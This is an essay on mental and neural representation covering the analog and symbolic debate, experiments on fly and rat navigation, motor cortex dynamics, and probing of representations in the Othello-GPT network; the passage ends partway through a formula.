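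A clock whose second hand ticks is therefore both discrete and analog. If Maley is right, Rockwell's quarrel with Fodor shouldn't depend on whether brains are continuous. Eliasmith (2001) argued that continuity isn't relevant to understanding cognition, and noise is one reason to agree with him. Suppose a neuron can fire at any rate from 0 to 100 times a second, but random variation hides differences of less than 10. The rest of the brain can then distinguish only about ten levels, or 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 10), however smoothly the rate varies. Rockwell could drop "continuous" and keep "analog", though this would weaken the connection with James, who cared about continuity most of all.

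### A column of 37 units and the numeral "37"

Maley points out in *Structural and Analog Representation* that a 74-centimetre column is literally taller than a 73-centimetre one, while the digits "74" are just a different pattern from "73". Each format makes some operations easy and others hard.

| Task | Column of 37 units | Numeral "37" |
|---|---|---|
| Find the greater of two values | Stand the two columns side by side | Compare the tens and, if they match, the units |
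| Add two values | Stack one column on the other | Add digit by digit and carry |
| Tell whether the value is odd | Count the units | Look at the last digit |
| Extend the range from 99 to 999 | Make the column about ten times taller | Add one digit |
| Express "not 37" or "37 or 41" | No obvious way | Write a few more symbols |

A creature that mainly needs to know which of two branches is nearer would do well to represent each distance by the height of a column rather than by digits. Comparing two heights takes almost no machinery, and a small disturbance to a column causes only a small error, whereas one wrong digit can turn 37 into 97.

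Numerals are better for anything a system has to copy many times. Suppose someone copies the column a hundred times, each time from the previous copy, with a random error of about half a unit. The errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of copies, and the last column will be off by about 5 units. A person copying digits can write a clean 7 even if the one in front of her is a little smudged, so the hundredth copy will usually be perfect.

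The two formats also differ in how much of the code is a matter of convention. *On representing information* describes digital and analog as two strategies for defining a code. It associates the digital strategy with defining the code case by case, as in a list, and the analog strategy with a rule that preserves structure. Arithmetic would go on as before if everyone agreed to swap the shapes of 3 and 8, but if a thermometer manufacturer swapped the column heights for 30 and 80 degrees, people could no longer tell which of two rooms was warmer by comparing the heights.

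### Are maps analog too?

Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* argues that analog representations, such as thermometers, and structural representations, such as maps, form a single class. Philosophers usually put maps in a separate class because their internal relations mirror relations in their targets. A thermometer has only one magnitude to vary, which seems too little to represent a city. Maley starts with what that magnitude varies with respect to. The height of a thermometer's column varies with the temperature of one spot over time. In a black-and-white photograph, the shade of grey varies with the brightness of the scene in the same way, but with respect to position, so shades further left in the photograph correspond to points further left in the scene.

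A photograph therefore preserves which points are brighter than others and how the points are arranged. Adding dimensions turns one representation into another. Thermometer readings drawn at their locations across a country make a weather map, and a series of photographs makes a film. A plan of a shopping centre is simpler in one respect, because each shop's mark is either there or not. The plan is analog because the distances and directions between the marks correspond to those between the shops.

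This one idea explains a great deal, but it seems to fit some structural representations badly. On a family tree, a line between two names mirrors the relation between parent and child. Being someone's parent isn't a matter of degree, and the length of the line has no meaning. The tree still satisfies the philosopher Chris Swoyer's definition of structural representation, which Maley quotes, because the pattern of relations in the tree mirrors a pattern in the family. Maley says that a supposedly structural representation that doesn't preserve magnitudes must be of another type, perhaps symbolic. This saves his thesis by narrowing the meaning of "structural". The thesis is more convincing for maps and pictures than for all diagrams.

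Simple detectors are another difficult case. Nirshberg and Shapiro, whose argument Maley discusses, imagine a spring scale that shows weight smoothly, then only in whole grams, then in steps of two grams, and so on. Eventually the scale distinguishes only objects under 100 kilograms from heavier ones. No single change seems large enough to stop the scale from being a structural representation, so they conclude that detectors are structural representations with very poor resolution.

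Maley agrees about the scale but doesn't think every detector belongs on it. His counterexample is a supermarket checkout belt, which stops when the shopping reaches the end. One kind of sensor could measure the distance to the nearest item and stop the belt when that distance falls below a threshold. An engineer could easily make this sensor show several distances instead of two states. Another kind stops the belt when something breaks a beam of light across it. This sensor can't be refined in the same way, because an item can't be more or less present. Maley counts only the distance sensor as a limiting case of analog representation.

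The belt stops in the same way with either sensor, though. The sensors differ in what an engineer could do with them, but nothing in the current checkout uses that difference. Maley can accept this because he is classifying formats, not explaining what makes something a representation. But his classification therefore can't answer Ramsey's objection that the frog's fly-detecting cells work like a relay, since a relay can pass on a graded signal as easily as a yes or a no.

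### The case for symbols

According to Eliasmith's *Moving Beyond Metaphors* (2003), Fodor thought the theoretical power of comparing minds with computers was a good reason to believe in a language of thought. In 1988, he and Zenon Pylyshyn published a more specific argument. People who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this connection between thoughts systematicity, and argued that a theory of the mind should explain why it holds. Phrases learned whole lack this connection, so a tourist with a phrase book can say "Where is the station?" without being able to say "The station is where?" Inner symbols that combine by rules would explain systematicity, and also how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts with a limited brain.

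Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks. If a network's states have no parts that stand for Mary and John, it could represent that Mary loves John without being able to represent that John loves Mary, and systematicity would be an accident. If its states do have such parts and combine them by rules, the network is just one way of building a language of thought, as transistors are one way of building a computer. A thermometer-like state looks even less promising because, although the height of its column could stand for how much Mary loves John, no part of the column would stand for Mary.

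Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman argued in *Discrete Thoughts* (2003) that any system that has to discriminate between two or more states needs discrete representations. When a traffic light turns amber, a driver may estimate her speed and her distance from the junction on a continuous scale, but she has to either stop or drive on. They concluded that the higher mental processes require discrete representations, although they recommended that cognitive science accept more than one kind of representation.

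The most recent major defence, *The Best Game in Town* (2023) by Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, relies on experiments. They name six properties that tend to occur together in a language-like format:

- discrete parts
- roles that are independent of what fills them, such as lover and beloved
- a structure of predicates and arguments, as in LOVES(Mary, John)
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
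- usefulness in many different inferences
- abstract content that isn't tied to one of the senses

A format could have one of these properties without the others, so if psychologists keep finding several of them together, a language of thought is a good explanation. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum believe that psychologists have found them together in adult reasoning, vision, infants and other animals. In some experiments on visual memory, people glance at several coloured, tilted shapes and sometimes forget a shape's colour but remember its tilt. We would expect this if memory stores the colour and the tilt as separate parts, but not if it stores something like a photograph, in which both would fade together.

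Another experiment tests reasoning with "or". A researcher hides one reward in either cup A or cup B, and another in either cup C or cup D, then shows that A is empty. B must now contain a reward, while C and D each have an even chance. Someone who avoided the empty cup but otherwise guessed would choose B a third of the time. Children of about three choose B much more often, and so do baboons, which have no language. They behave as though they had reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B".

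### Systematic thought without sentences

Discreteness is the easiest of these demands to meet. Schoner (2019) describes networks whose activity changes continuously but settles into stable attractor states. When one state loses stability, the network moves to another, which can produce a decision or a sequence of mental states. The driver at the amber light could work like this, with one attractor for braking and another for going on. So Dietrich and Markman may be right that she needs discrete states, but discrete states alone don't give her a language of thought, which also needs a grammar.

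Systematicity doesn't obviously require sentences either. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that maps are systematic too. A person who can draw a map with the church north of the pub can swap the two marks to draw one with the pub north of the church. The map has reusable parts and a rule for combining them, and on Maley's account it is also analog. Camp accepts that maps are less expressive than sentences. It is hard to draw a map showing that the keys are *not* in the kitchen, or that they are in either the kitchen or the car.

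The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how a network could represent who loves whom without storing a separate symbol for each person. Suppose Mary is the pair of numbers (2, 1) and John is (1, 3). The role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). To put a person into a role, the network multiplies each of the person's numbers by each of the role's numbers. To represent the whole thought, it adds the results:

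Mary as lover: (1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8)

John as beloved: (0.8, −0.6, 2.4, −1.8)

Mary loves John: (2.0, 1.0, 3.0, −1.0)

With the roles exchanged, the same steps give (2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8) for "John loves Mary". No single number in either list stands for Mary, but the network can recover the pair that does. To find the lover in "Mary loves John", it multiplies the first two numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results, which gives 2, then does the same with the last two numbers, which gives 1. The pair (2, 1) stands for Mary. A network that can carry out these steps for one thought can carry them out for the other.

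Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a symbol has to be physically present in a thought to have effects there, and that the symbol for Mary is no longer present in the sum. They added that a network doesn't have to use Smolensky's method. But a symbolic system doesn't have to be systematic either, since a programmer could write a grammar that allows "Mary loves John" and forbids the reverse. In both cases, something else has to explain why people ended up with the general ability. Evolution and learning may favour general methods because they use fewer resources.

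Smolensky's method gives Rockwell only limited support. The numbers in its code can vary continuously, but none rises or falls with anything about Mary, so the code isn't analog by Maley's definition. The method shows that a continuous system can do what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only symbols could do, but it doesn't settle whether an analog system can.

Reasoning with "or" is a better test. The philosopher Michael Rescorla has argued that animals can succeed at tasks like the one with the cups by adjusting probabilities, without any logical symbols. An analog device could do this. On a seesaw with cup A at one end and cup B at the other, the height of each end could stand for how likely that cup is to contain the reward. The seesaw starts level. Seeing that A is empty pushes A's end to the ground and raises B's. A second seesaw, for C and D, stays level, so B's end is the highest. This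 produces the right choice, but only for two cups that someone has already joined together. A person who understands "or" can apply it to cups, suspects in a murder or the roots of an equation, and can combine it with "not" and "if". Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum can better explain this generality, though baboons choosing between cups don't clearly show it.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rockwell says only that biological cognition *often* relies on analog representation, and defenders of the language of thought accept that brains also use other formats. They even draw the line in a similar place. Rockwell's clearest cases of representation are hypotheses, such as the cyclist's idea that she has either a soft tyre or a bent wheel, and these are the thoughts for which "or" and "not" are most useful. He might still say that the symbols rest on something continuous.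 *Attractor Spaces as Modules*, his 2005 paper listed in the reading list *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, proposes a "semi-eliminative reduction" of symbolic AI to dynamical systems theory.

### Does the middle position hold?

A critic on Chemero's side can accept everything Maley says about format and deny that it shows anything about representation. If covariation isn't content, as Hutto and Myin insist, then covariation that preserves order isn't content either. Maley's own example is a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office, whose temperature probably rises and falls with that of the air. The statue's temperature fits his definition of the analog format, but it doesn't represent the air. According to the dissertation *Whither Internal Representations?*, internal representations mediate the symbolic processing in digital computers but not the processing in analog ones, and the brain's visual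 processing is analog, although it sometimes produces representations. If this is right, the state that rises and falls with the cyclist's tilt is a link in a causal chain, and calling it an "analog representation" only relabels it.

In 2004, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defended the view that inner states get their content by sharing a structure with the things they represent. This view has an advantage over theories that derive content from evolutionary history, because the structure is a physical fact about the states as they are now and so can help explain what an animal does. A rat assembled by lightning, like the frog in the swamp, would still have an inner map and could use it to find its way, even with no evolutionary history.

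But shared structure is easy to find. A column that rises from 0 to 100 mirrors temperatures, but it mirrors people's ages and exam marks equally well. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that structure alone can't determine what a representation is about, and Maley agrees. Structure alone can't even show that something is a representation. Neighbouring neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to neighbouring places in view, so that area contains a map in the geometrical sense. But Marc Artiga points out that this arrangement might have arisen because it saved energy as the brain developed, and that perhaps nothing later in the visual system depends on it.

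The defender therefore needs to show that the animal uses the structure, which Shea calls exploiting it. To do this, the animal must do more than respond to one magnitude at a time. The governor's valve responds to the angle of the arms at each moment, but no part of the governor compares one angle with another. A dog that chooses the nearer of two hidden bones might have two inner magnitudes, one for each distance, and a mechanism that detects which is smaller. In that case, a relation between inner states guides the dog because it corresponds to a relation between the distances. If an experimenter could swap the two magnitudes, the dog should run to the farther bone.

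By this standard, Rockwell's position is weakest for skilled, unreflective activity, which seems to suit it best. The cyclist's steering may need no more than the governor has, and in that case his position is close to Chemero's. It is much stronger for animals that store magnitudes and combine them. Desert ants wander many metres in search of food and then walk straight back to the nest. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then glued stilts to their legs for the walk home. These ants walked about 15 metres before they began searching for the nest, while other ants, whose legs the researchers had shortened, walked only about 6. The ants apparently stored the distance they had walked in terms of their steps, so their error on the way home depended on the length of their legs.

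A radical can call this record a lasting change without content, but it is hard to explain where the ants stopped without saying that the recorded distance was wrong. But behaviour alone doesn't reveal the record's format. An ant could keep its total as a level that rises with every step or as something closer to a written number, and it would walk 5 metres past the nest either way.

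## What do recordings from brains show?

Researchers can record neurons in a fruit fly while it keeps track of a direction. A recording alone shows only a correlation. To show that the fly uses the activity, researchers also have to change the activity and see whether the fly's behaviour changes to match. Decoupled use is harder to show, because the activity has to guide the fly while the activity's target isn't affecting the fly.

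### The fly's compass

The ellipsoid body is a ring-shaped structure in the middle of a fly's brain. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman recorded from neurons that each cover one wedge of this ring. They held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen whose picture turned whenever the fly turned the ball. The active neurons formed a single cluster, or "bump", which moved round the ring as the fly turned. There was still only one bump when the screen showed two identical stripes, so the ring was tracking the fly's heading and not copying the scene.

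Seelig and Jayaraman changed what the fly saw without manipulating its neurons. When they made a stripe jump sideways, the bump moved to match. In darkness, the bump kept following the fly's turns, though less accurately over time. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, traced this tracking to neurons that respond to turns in one direction or the other and shift the bump accordingly. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

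A simplified equation captures these findings:

dφ/dt = g·ω + k·sin(θ − φ)

φ is the heading that corresponds to the bump's position, ω is how fast the fly is turning, and g is how far the bump moves for each degree of turn. The landmarks indicate a heading θ, and k is how strongly they pull the bump towards it. In the dark, k is zero, so if g is 0.9 instead of 1, the bump moves only 324 degrees when the fly turns a full circle and ends up 36 degrees off. If the fly stands still in the dark, φ stays at whatever value it has, so the bump can rest anywhere on the ring.

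Researchers call a network with such a ring of resting states a ring attractor. Theorists proposed these networks several decades ago but, according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), biologists had trouble finding ring-like circuits in brains. The fly's compass, a favourite example of representation, is therefore also a success for dynamical modelling.

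The same bump position can correspond to different directions in different flies. North might be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (2025) attributes the difference to learned changes in the connections between visual neurons and the compass neurons.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to activate neurons in one part of the ring in tethered, flying flies. An artificial bump appeared there and the original one faded. When they turned the light off, the new bump stayed there for several seconds or drifted gradually to neighbouring positions, as it should in a ring attractor. In a network where the wedges simply competed, it would sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away. But replacing the bump didn't significantly disturb the flies' behaviour.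 So although researchers can set the state of the compass, the experiment doesn't show that the fly steers by it.

Better evidence of steering comes from Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*. They waited until the bump was holding steady, which suggested that the fly was trying to walk in a straight line. They then puffed a chemical onto neurons that send input to the compass, making the bump jump although the fly hadn't turned. The fly typically turned in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest route, and in 40% of trials the bump did return to its old position.

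Suppose a fly is walking north and the bump jumps to the position for east. The fly turns left until the bump is back at north, and is now facing west. Its turn would have been correct if it had been facing east. This is about as clear a case of misrepresentation as any in neuroscience. However, the evidence comes from only four flies, and the chemical might also have affected steering without acting through the compass.

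The compass is decouplable in Chemero's weaker sense. A fly standing motionless in the dark still has a heading, just as a tennis ball is still there during a blink, but the compass gets no information about that heading from landmarks or movement. Neural activity that stood for a direction the fly isn't facing would be a stronger case.

### Where the fly is trying to go

Flies sometimes choose an arbitrary direction and walk along it for hundreds of body lengths. To do this, a fly needs to compare the direction it is facing with the direction it wants to go. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for the goal direction in neurons called FC2 cells, which also have a bump of activity. They suddenly moved the landmark by 90 degrees, as if the fly had been spun round. In trials where the fly later turned back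 to its old heading, so that its goal had presumably not changed, the compass bump moved by about 90 degrees but the FC2 bump, on average, stayed where it was.

The researchers then used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two places, about half the width of the structure apart. If the bump's position stands for a goal, the two places should stand for roughly opposite directions. The flies walked in different directions depending on which place the laser activated, 166 degrees apart on average. Flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch direction when the laser switched places.

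Another group of neurons, the PFL3 cells, receives both signals. Some of these cells promote right turns and others promote left turns. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that each group receives a shifted copy of the heading signal, with the copies about 120 degrees apart. In a simplified version, if the goal is d degrees to the right of the heading, the two outputs, measured from their resting level, are:

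right = cos(d − 60°)

left = cos(d + 60°)

right − left = 2 sin 60° sin d ≈ 1.7 sin d

If the goal is 40 degrees to the fly's right, the right-turn cells give 0.94 and the left-turn cells give −0.17, so the fly turns right. Once it faces the goal, both groups give 0.5 and it goes straight. In dynamical terms, facing the goal is an attractor, and facing exactly the opposite way is an unstable equilibrium.

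The same equations describe a comparison between two inner states, whereas Watt's governor involves no such comparison. The difference between two bump positions guides the fly because it corresponds to a difference between two directions in the world. Defenders of analog representation need to find this kind of use.

The goal signal is the clearest case of decoupled use in the fly. It stays in place when the fly's view changes, it guides turning, and it concerns a direction the fly may not be facing. But it can't be false in the way the compass can. When the laser moves the goal bump, the fly acquires a new goal rather than making a mistake, so the signal is more like an instruction than a map.

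These experiments also bear on Chemero's claim that representational descriptions add nothing to an explanation. Because the researchers already thought the compass bump stood for the fly's heading, they looked for a second signal that stood for its goal in the same coordinates. They also predicted that moving this second signal would change the flies' walking direction by about 180 degrees. Chemero could reply that the wiring diagram would have led them to the same neurons, but the wiring alone gives no reason to expect a change of that size.

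Newer work makes it less likely that the goal signal is specific to one task. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) reports that when a fly has left a plume of odour, FC2 cells signal the direction of the plume's edge before the fly returns to it. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) had flies walk in virtual reality for a week or more. Many kept roughly the same preferred direction and resumed it after twelve hours of darkness. A bump of activity that lasts for seconds can't explain that, so something else in the fly must store the direction overnight. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show what that is.

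### Places where the rat is not

The most cited evidence in rats comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. If researchers record enough of these cells while a rat explores, they can later estimate its location from the cells' activity alone. When the estimate differs from the rat's actual location, the cells may be doing something other than tracking its current position.

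Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) recorded from up to 250 hippocampal neurons at once as rats searched a two-metre-square arena with 36 food wells. Each day, one well was "home". Every other reward came from it, and the rewards in between came from wells the rat couldn't predict. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that corresponded to a path from its current position to the home well. These sequences matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even when the combination of start and goal was new to the rat.

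The activity was decoupled, because it concerned places the rat hadn't yet reached. But Pfeiffer and Foster didn't manipulate any neurons, so their results show that the sequence correlated with the rat's future path, not that the rat used the sequence to choose that path. The rat might have chosen its path by some other means that also influenced the place cells.

Activity about distant places is common, but later studies give reasons not to assume that it is a plan. Anna Gillespie and her colleagues (2021) used a maze in which the rewarded arm kept changing, and found that the sequences reflected past experience, such as previously rewarded places, rather than the rat's next choice. In 2025, Abraham Vollan, Richard Gardner, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser described faster "sweeps" of activity that run outwards from a moving rat's position, alternating between left and right. Some sweeps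 reach places the rat has never visited and can't enter. This pattern fits a system that samples the surrounding space regardless of the rat's plans.

In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and his colleagues interrupted the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which many such sequences occur, and rats became worse at a task that required remembering where they had just been. This showed that the bursts mattered for the task. But because the interruption wiped out everything in each burst, it did not show that a sequence for one particular path led the rat to take it.

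Chongxi Lai, Shinsuke Tanaka, Timothy Harris and Albert Lee (2023) had rats control the activity themselves. They recorded place cells as a rat ran on a treadmill through a virtual arena, and trained a computer program to estimate the rat's location from the cells' activity. Then they disconnected the treadmill and let the program's estimate control what the rat saw. In one task, the rat had to move itself to a goal. In the other, it stayed in one spot and had to move an object to the goal and keep it there. Rats succeeded at both by producing the patterns of activity that their place cells had shown at those locations while they were running.

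This is a good case of decoupled use. A rat sitting in one place produced and sustained the pattern for another place because an object was supposed to go there. A sceptic could point out that the researchers had built the link between the place cells and the object, and that people can learn to move a cursor with brain activity that stands for nothing in particular. But the program had learned the patterns from the rat's own running, and the goal could be anywhere in the arena, so a rat that had learned only one useful trick would have failed. The experiment shows that rats can call up place patterns to suit a goal, but not that they do this when they plan a route through a real arena.

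That requires something in the animal's own brain to respond to the pattern. Nick Robinson and his colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick for a reward at a certain point in a virtual corridor, then used light to activate a few of their place cells. When they activated the cells for the rewarded point, the mice tended to start licking too early. Like the flies whose compass had jumped, the mice behaved as they would have elsewhere.

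### Reaching as rotation

The best evidence for a dynamical reading comes from the motor cortex, the brain area most directly involved in voluntary movement. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues found that many of its neurons fire fastest when a monkey reaches in one particular direction, and more slowly the further the reach is from that direction. But the neurons' activity changes in complicated ways during a single movement, and a neuron's preferred direction can be different at the start and the end. These changes complicate the natural conclusion that the neurons represent the direction of the reach.

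Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and their colleagues (2012) stopped asking what each neuron stood for. They treated the firing rates of all the recorded neurons as a point in a high-dimensional space, and asked whether the point's position determined where it would go next. Monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached. In certain two-dimensional views of the space, the point moved in an arc, and it went round in the same direction for straight and curved reaches alike. Two equations describe the simplest motion of this kind:

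dx₁/dt = −ω·x₂

dx₂/dt = ω·x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are patterns of activity across many neurons, and ω is the speed of rotation. The point (x₁, x₂) circles the origin at a constant distance. Suppose the command to a muscle is proportional to x₂. If the point starts at (1, 0), x₂ is sin ωt, so the command begins at zero and builds up. If it starts at (0, 2), x₂ is 2 cos ωt, so the command begins at its strongest and fades. One rule can therefore produce many different commands from different starting points, and neither x₁ nor x₂ has to stand for the direction or speed of the hand.

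The rotations might not show what they seem to, though. Mikhail Lebedev and his colleagues (2019) argued that the same analysis will find rotation in almost any group of neurons whose activity peaks in a consistent order. In 2021, Hari Teja Kalidindi and his colleagues trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm, and found that feedback from the arm was enough to produce rotations, even after they removed the connections that let a network's activity feed back on itself. They also found rotations in monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and the position of the body.

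That result counts against the view that the motor cortex generates the rotations alone, and it fits Chemero's view that behaviour comes from a loop that runs through the body. In 2025, Emily Oby and her colleagues provided evidence that the brain's own wiring also constrains the activity. They had monkeys control a display with their motor cortex, then challenged them to produce a natural sequence of activity in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it, as we would expect if the connections among neurons determine which state can follow which.

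The dynamical account explains how the activity at one moment leads to the activity at the next, which a list of preferred directions doesn't. But it still leaves a candidate for representation. While a monkey waits for the signal, the point sits at a starting position that depends on the reach the monkey is about to make and helps shape it. Like the fly's goal signal, this starting position could count as an instruction for a movement that hasn't happened yet. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that each neuron in the motor cortex is a label for some feature of the movement, but much weaker evidence against representation in general.

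### Observed or unobserved?

In *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, which are therefore as real as neurons. They think philosophers have been wrong to treat these representations as merely hypothetical. An experiment by Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome (1990) is an example of the kind of evidence that supports their view. Monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while the researchers stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to motion in one direction. The monkeys then reported that direction more often.

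Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, reaches the opposite conclusion, but about a narrower class of representations. He criticises philosophers who hold that the representations in neuroscience are structural, like maps, and who want the content of those representations to play a causal role in the brain's mechanisms. He adopts a standard definition, under which such a representation must resemble its target in structure, guide action through that resemblance, work when decoupled from the target, and allow the system to detect errors. The structural resemblance requires each part of the representation to correspond to one part of the target.

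Facchin argues that brains contain nothing of this kind. He grants that single neurons indicate things, but sees no principled way to divide a neuron's response into parts that match the parts of a face or a moving bar. Maps on the surface of the brain have parts, but he doubts that their layout guides anything. In an experiment he cites, rats received infrared sensors wired to the part of the brain that maps the body. Rats whose wiring scrambled the map learned more slowly than those whose wiring respected it, but eventually did just as well.

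Facchin's more general objection is that neurons rarely respond to only one thing. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events. He argues that if a cell corresponds to several things, its relations to other cells have no single meaning, so the cells do not form a map.

Thomson and Piccinini could accept nearly all of these findings, but they disagree with Facchin about what a neural representation has to be. For them, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of guiding behaviour towards it. The neurons that respond to moving dots therefore qualify whether or not they resemble motion. Facchin's argument is about representations that work by resemblance, so it counts against their view only if we add a premise close to Ramsey's, that a state which merely indicates something is not a representation.

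The fly's compass is a harder case for Facchin than maps on the surface of the brain. Its neurons could sit anywhere as long as they kept their connections, which make the activity move between neighbouring directions in the right order. The bump of activity covers about a quarter of the ring, so each neuron is active over a wide range of headings and fails the one-to-one test, but the position of the whole bump passes it. Facchin would object to using the bump's position, because he extends his negative verdict to whole spaces of neural activity. But the experiments show that moving the bump turns the fly, which is a reason to choose its position that doesn't depend on philosophical preference.

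Facchin's condition about errors is harder to satisfy. When a landmark reappears after a period of darkness, it shifts the bump back to the correct position, which corrects the error. It is unclear whether this counts as detecting the error, because a radiator valve also corrects a cold room without detecting that anything is wrong.

### What researchers mean by the word

Thomson and Piccinini rely on what neuroscientists do in the laboratory. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery studied what neuroscientists and other researchers mean by "representation". Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, interviewed them along with three of their critics. Favela and Machery had sent a survey to several thousand researchers and received about 800 replies from neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and others. Participants read short descriptions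 of experiments, such as one in which part of a person's brain becomes active when she sees faces, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the activity was about the faces, carried information about them or represented them. The descriptions varied in how many neurons were involved, how reliably they responded and whether the rest of the brain used the response.

Many answers fell near the middle of the scale. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept is unclear, meaning that calling something a representation commits researchers to very little. They also called it confused, because neuroscientists were very reluctant to say that brain activity misrepresents anything. If the "face" activity occurred when someone saw a house, the neuroscientists wouldn't say it misrepresented the house as a face. In Favela and Machery's view, neuroscientists use "representation" both for mere signs, like smoke,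 and for actual representations, like maps.

The first conclusion seems weaker than the second. A careful scientist might give a middling answer because a short description doesn't tell her enough. Middlebrooks also reports that Rosa Cao, one of the critics, thinks researchers use the word confidently in ways the survey didn't capture. The reluctance to speak of misrepresentation is more telling, because by most philosophers' standards a state that can't be wrong isn't a representation. Yet some researchers do speak of error when an experiment gives them reason to. Rayshubskiy and colleagues, for example, describe a "mismatch (error)" between the fly's goal and its perceived heading.

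Favela and Machery saw a choice between reforming the concept of representation, eliminating it, and trying to understand why such an imprecise word is so useful. Favela would like to eliminate it. Machery has become sceptical of reform because scientists tend to ignore or distort the definitions philosophers give them. He is more interested in whether the vagueness helps. They compare the concept to "gene", a word that may help molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other because neither group insists on an exact meaning. Cao replied that scientists themselves gradually sharpened the concept of temperature, though Machery noted that this took hundreds of years.

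The neuroscientist John Krakauer, who was the most impatient with the survey, thinks that anyone who spent a week on a neurology ward would stop doubting that people have mental representations, because diseases such as Alzheimer's selectively destroy them. But he thinks these have nothing to do with what neuroscientists usually call a representation, which is activity that carries information about a stimulus. Cao would let neuroscientists keep the word for such activity, as long as nobody pretends that finding it explains thought. That seems the right worry to have about place cells, because their firing sequences look so much like a rat imagining its route.

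Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, defends the word "representation" without defining it. He thinks it helps scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another, as engineers do when they describe voltages in a circuit as ones and zeros. A researcher who thinks of the fly's neurons as standing for directions can use the geometry of a circle to work out how they should interact. This explains why the word is so useful even to people who can't define it. But this explanation applies equally well whether or not the compass affects the fly's steering, and researchers had to move the bump of neural activity to find out whether it does.

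## How do researchers test whether a trained network represents something?

Experiments on artificial networks are much easier than experiments on brains, though the results can be just as hard to interpret. To test whether a fly steers by its compass, researchers had to puff a chemical onto a few neurons, and they couldn't be sure that it affected nothing else. In an artificial network, they can record every activation exactly, change any of them and run the network again on the same input.

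Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a network's activations represent a property of its inputs if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

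Harding took these criteria from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and regards them as parts of a theory of representation, not a complete definition. Someone who favours Millikan's or Shea's theory of content could adopt them and add others. The criteria already exclude the loose engineering sense in which every activation is a representation. Experimenters can test each criterion.

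### The procedure

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

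The network was trained only on lists of moves, such as "E3" or "F4", from 20 million games in which the moves were legal but otherwise random. It learned to predict a legal next move. Nothing in the training data stated that there was a board, or that E3 is next to F3. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

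The network might have managed this with a long list of correlations between moves, or it might have kept track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues went through five steps:

1. They ran the network on many games and recorded its activation after each move, which was a list of 512 numbers at each of eight layers.
2. They trained a probe to predict from the activation whether each square was black, white or empty.
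3. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.
4. They changed the activation until the probe reported a different board.
5. They let the network finish its computation and checked whether the moves it predicted were legal on the new board.

The simplest probe is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Multiplying x by W gives each answer a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2 for "empty", 0 for "black" and −1 for "white" become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Training the probe adjusts W but doesn't change the network.

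### Do the activations carry the information?

Harding's test for Information is whether researchers can find a probe that succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on. This works because a probe's success puts a lower limit on mutual information:

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

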